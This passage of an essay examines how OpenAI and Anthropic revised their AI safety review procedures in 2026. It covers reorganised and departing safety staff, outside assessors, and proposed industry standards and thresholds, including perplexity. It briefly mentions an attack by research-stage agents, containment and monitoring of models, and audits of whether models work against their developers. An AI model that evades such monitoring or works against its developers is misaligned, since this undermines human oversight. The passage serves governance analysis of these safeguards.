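| Research | Isolated environments that contain the model |
| Internal deployment | Tests of alignment and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale |

A review before internal deployment fills a serious gap in the usual release procedure, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The agents were still in the research stage, which comes before that review. During that stage, protection depends on the isolated environment and the monitoring.

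It is less clear who settles a disagreement. OpenAI may refer the results of these reviews to the Safety Advisory Group but is not required to, so someone outside the group decides which results it sees. If the people running a project make that choice, they could have the most reason to withhold the most doubtful cases.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

While adding these checks, OpenAI was also reorganising the people who would carry them out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that in July the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. In a memo, chief research officer Mark Chen said OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions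 about models and launches.

In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had at the end of July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders responsible for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, so they disagree mainly about whether the arrangement still counts as a team.

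Whether the specialists still work together matters more for the review. A cybersecurity specialist might find that a model falls just short of the cybersecurity threshold, while a colleague finds the same for self-improvement. Each could reasonably report no cause for alarm, and perhaps nobody would ask what a model with both abilities could do. Constantin similarly argues that no single team now has the whole picture.

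Moving specialists closer to the researchers could also improve the review, because the specialists would hear about a new ability sooner. A reorganisation that keeps the same people also preserves much of their knowledge of who can do what, and this kind of knowledge helped Guo's teams with a new task. They may still have to learn whom to tell about what.

Departures are harder to make up for. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names several safety leaders who had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. In October, The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches, had left. He blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next and thought new rules alone would not fix it. Having just resigned,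 he may have taken a more negative view than those who stayed, but few people had seen as many reviews.

The turnover began before 2026. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* had already reported that only two of the five executives among the original members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee were still in the same or similar roles. Successors can learn from a written procedure which reports to request, but they are less likely to learn from it which tester's doubts to take seriously.

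### How the revisions compare with the field studies

Judged by the conditions from the field studies, and by whether a trigger fixed in advance prompts revision, the companies' public accounts compare as follows:

| | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, May to November |
|---|---|---|
| What stayed fixed | Existing safeguards | Capability thresholds and the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who is responsible for revision | Anthropic, which can change the policy at any time | The Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework; named executives can propose changes to the legal framework |
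| What prompts revision | No fixed trigger, but a risk report every three to six months | A breach and a possible Critical rating; for the legal framework, also a yearly review |
| Rehearsal | None that outsiders know of | Smaller training runs before the largest one |

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must update its legal framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

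Anthropic has the better timetable, because models change much less in three to six months than between yearly reviews. But a risk report doesn't oblige anyone to change the procedure. Anthropic could publish on time for years and describe a growing danger accurately while the same people keep making decisions in the same way.

OpenAI began revising its approval procedures after a breach, which is a poor trigger because it comes after the harm. It then rehearsed more than Anthropic is known to have done, holding back its largest reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. The smaller runs tested equipment and monitoring, but they did not necessarily give the research lead or the chief scientist practice at refusing a run that colleagues had spent months preparing.

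The companies have published little about participation, the condition with the broadest support in the field studies. Testers and advisers may have helped write the new rules, but outsiders don't know how many did, or whether testers and advisers will be able to object after seeing the first results.

### What outsiders can check

Much of what is known about the new procedures comes from the companies' own statements. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that its monitoring usually raises an alert within 30 minutes, that a model can't skip a stage, and that senior reviewers take their approvals seriously. They also rely on Anthropic to say whether its board or trust would block a model in practice.

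Some of these procedures may change. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

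The terms limit what the assessors can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction matters because the accident investigators learned a great deal from what engineers and managers said about their decisions. thezvi considers the access narrower than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

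These assessments also mainly cover models and safeguards during training and internal use. They could show that a monitor misses dangerous behaviour, but they might not show that an executive approved a model after a colleague had objected. thezvi reports that METR questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. An outside reader can therefore fault a company's reasoning even when its conclusion seems right.

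### Proposals for common standards

A developer that stops alone bears the cost and may barely reduce the risk if others sell equally dangerous models. Several proposals in 2026 were meant to solve this by applying the same procedure to every leading developer, but they differed on who could stop a model.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body backed by the US government. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI expressed support. Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the legal power to block unsafe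 models.

Semafor's *View* describes how the US government had begun asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. A review at that point would miss harm that a model does during training or internal use. The government did not plan to publish its criteria. Secrecy might help protect information about cyber weapons, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing that a test no longer fits the danger.

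OpenAI's broader proposal in September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calls for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents, especially for AI systems that help to develop their successors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the proposal includes rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release. They could help companies and governments to compare dangers without giving anyone the power to act on the comparison. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

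On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed limits on how far AI systems should surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first threshold would concern whether people can reliably monitor a model. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that common standards are meant to keep careful developers from falling behind competitors, and that OpenAI cited what it had lost by pausing in September.

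OpenAI wants to use perplexity, among other measures, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to 1 in 5 would lower the perplexity to 5, which is better.

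Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that developers can calculate often and with little computing power. To compare their models fairly, developers would have to use the same text, divide it up in the same way, and make sure that no model had seen it in training. A more serious weakness is that perplexity mostly reflects what a model has learned from reading. Reinforcement learning or new tools could make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. Gains of this kind had already made Anthropic's "effective compute" an unreliable trigger for reviews. Perplexity alone would miss them too, so developers would need the other measures to catch them.

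*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. Even if developers agreed on the score at which a review must begin, they could still disagree about whether anyone could monitor the model well enough to let training continue.
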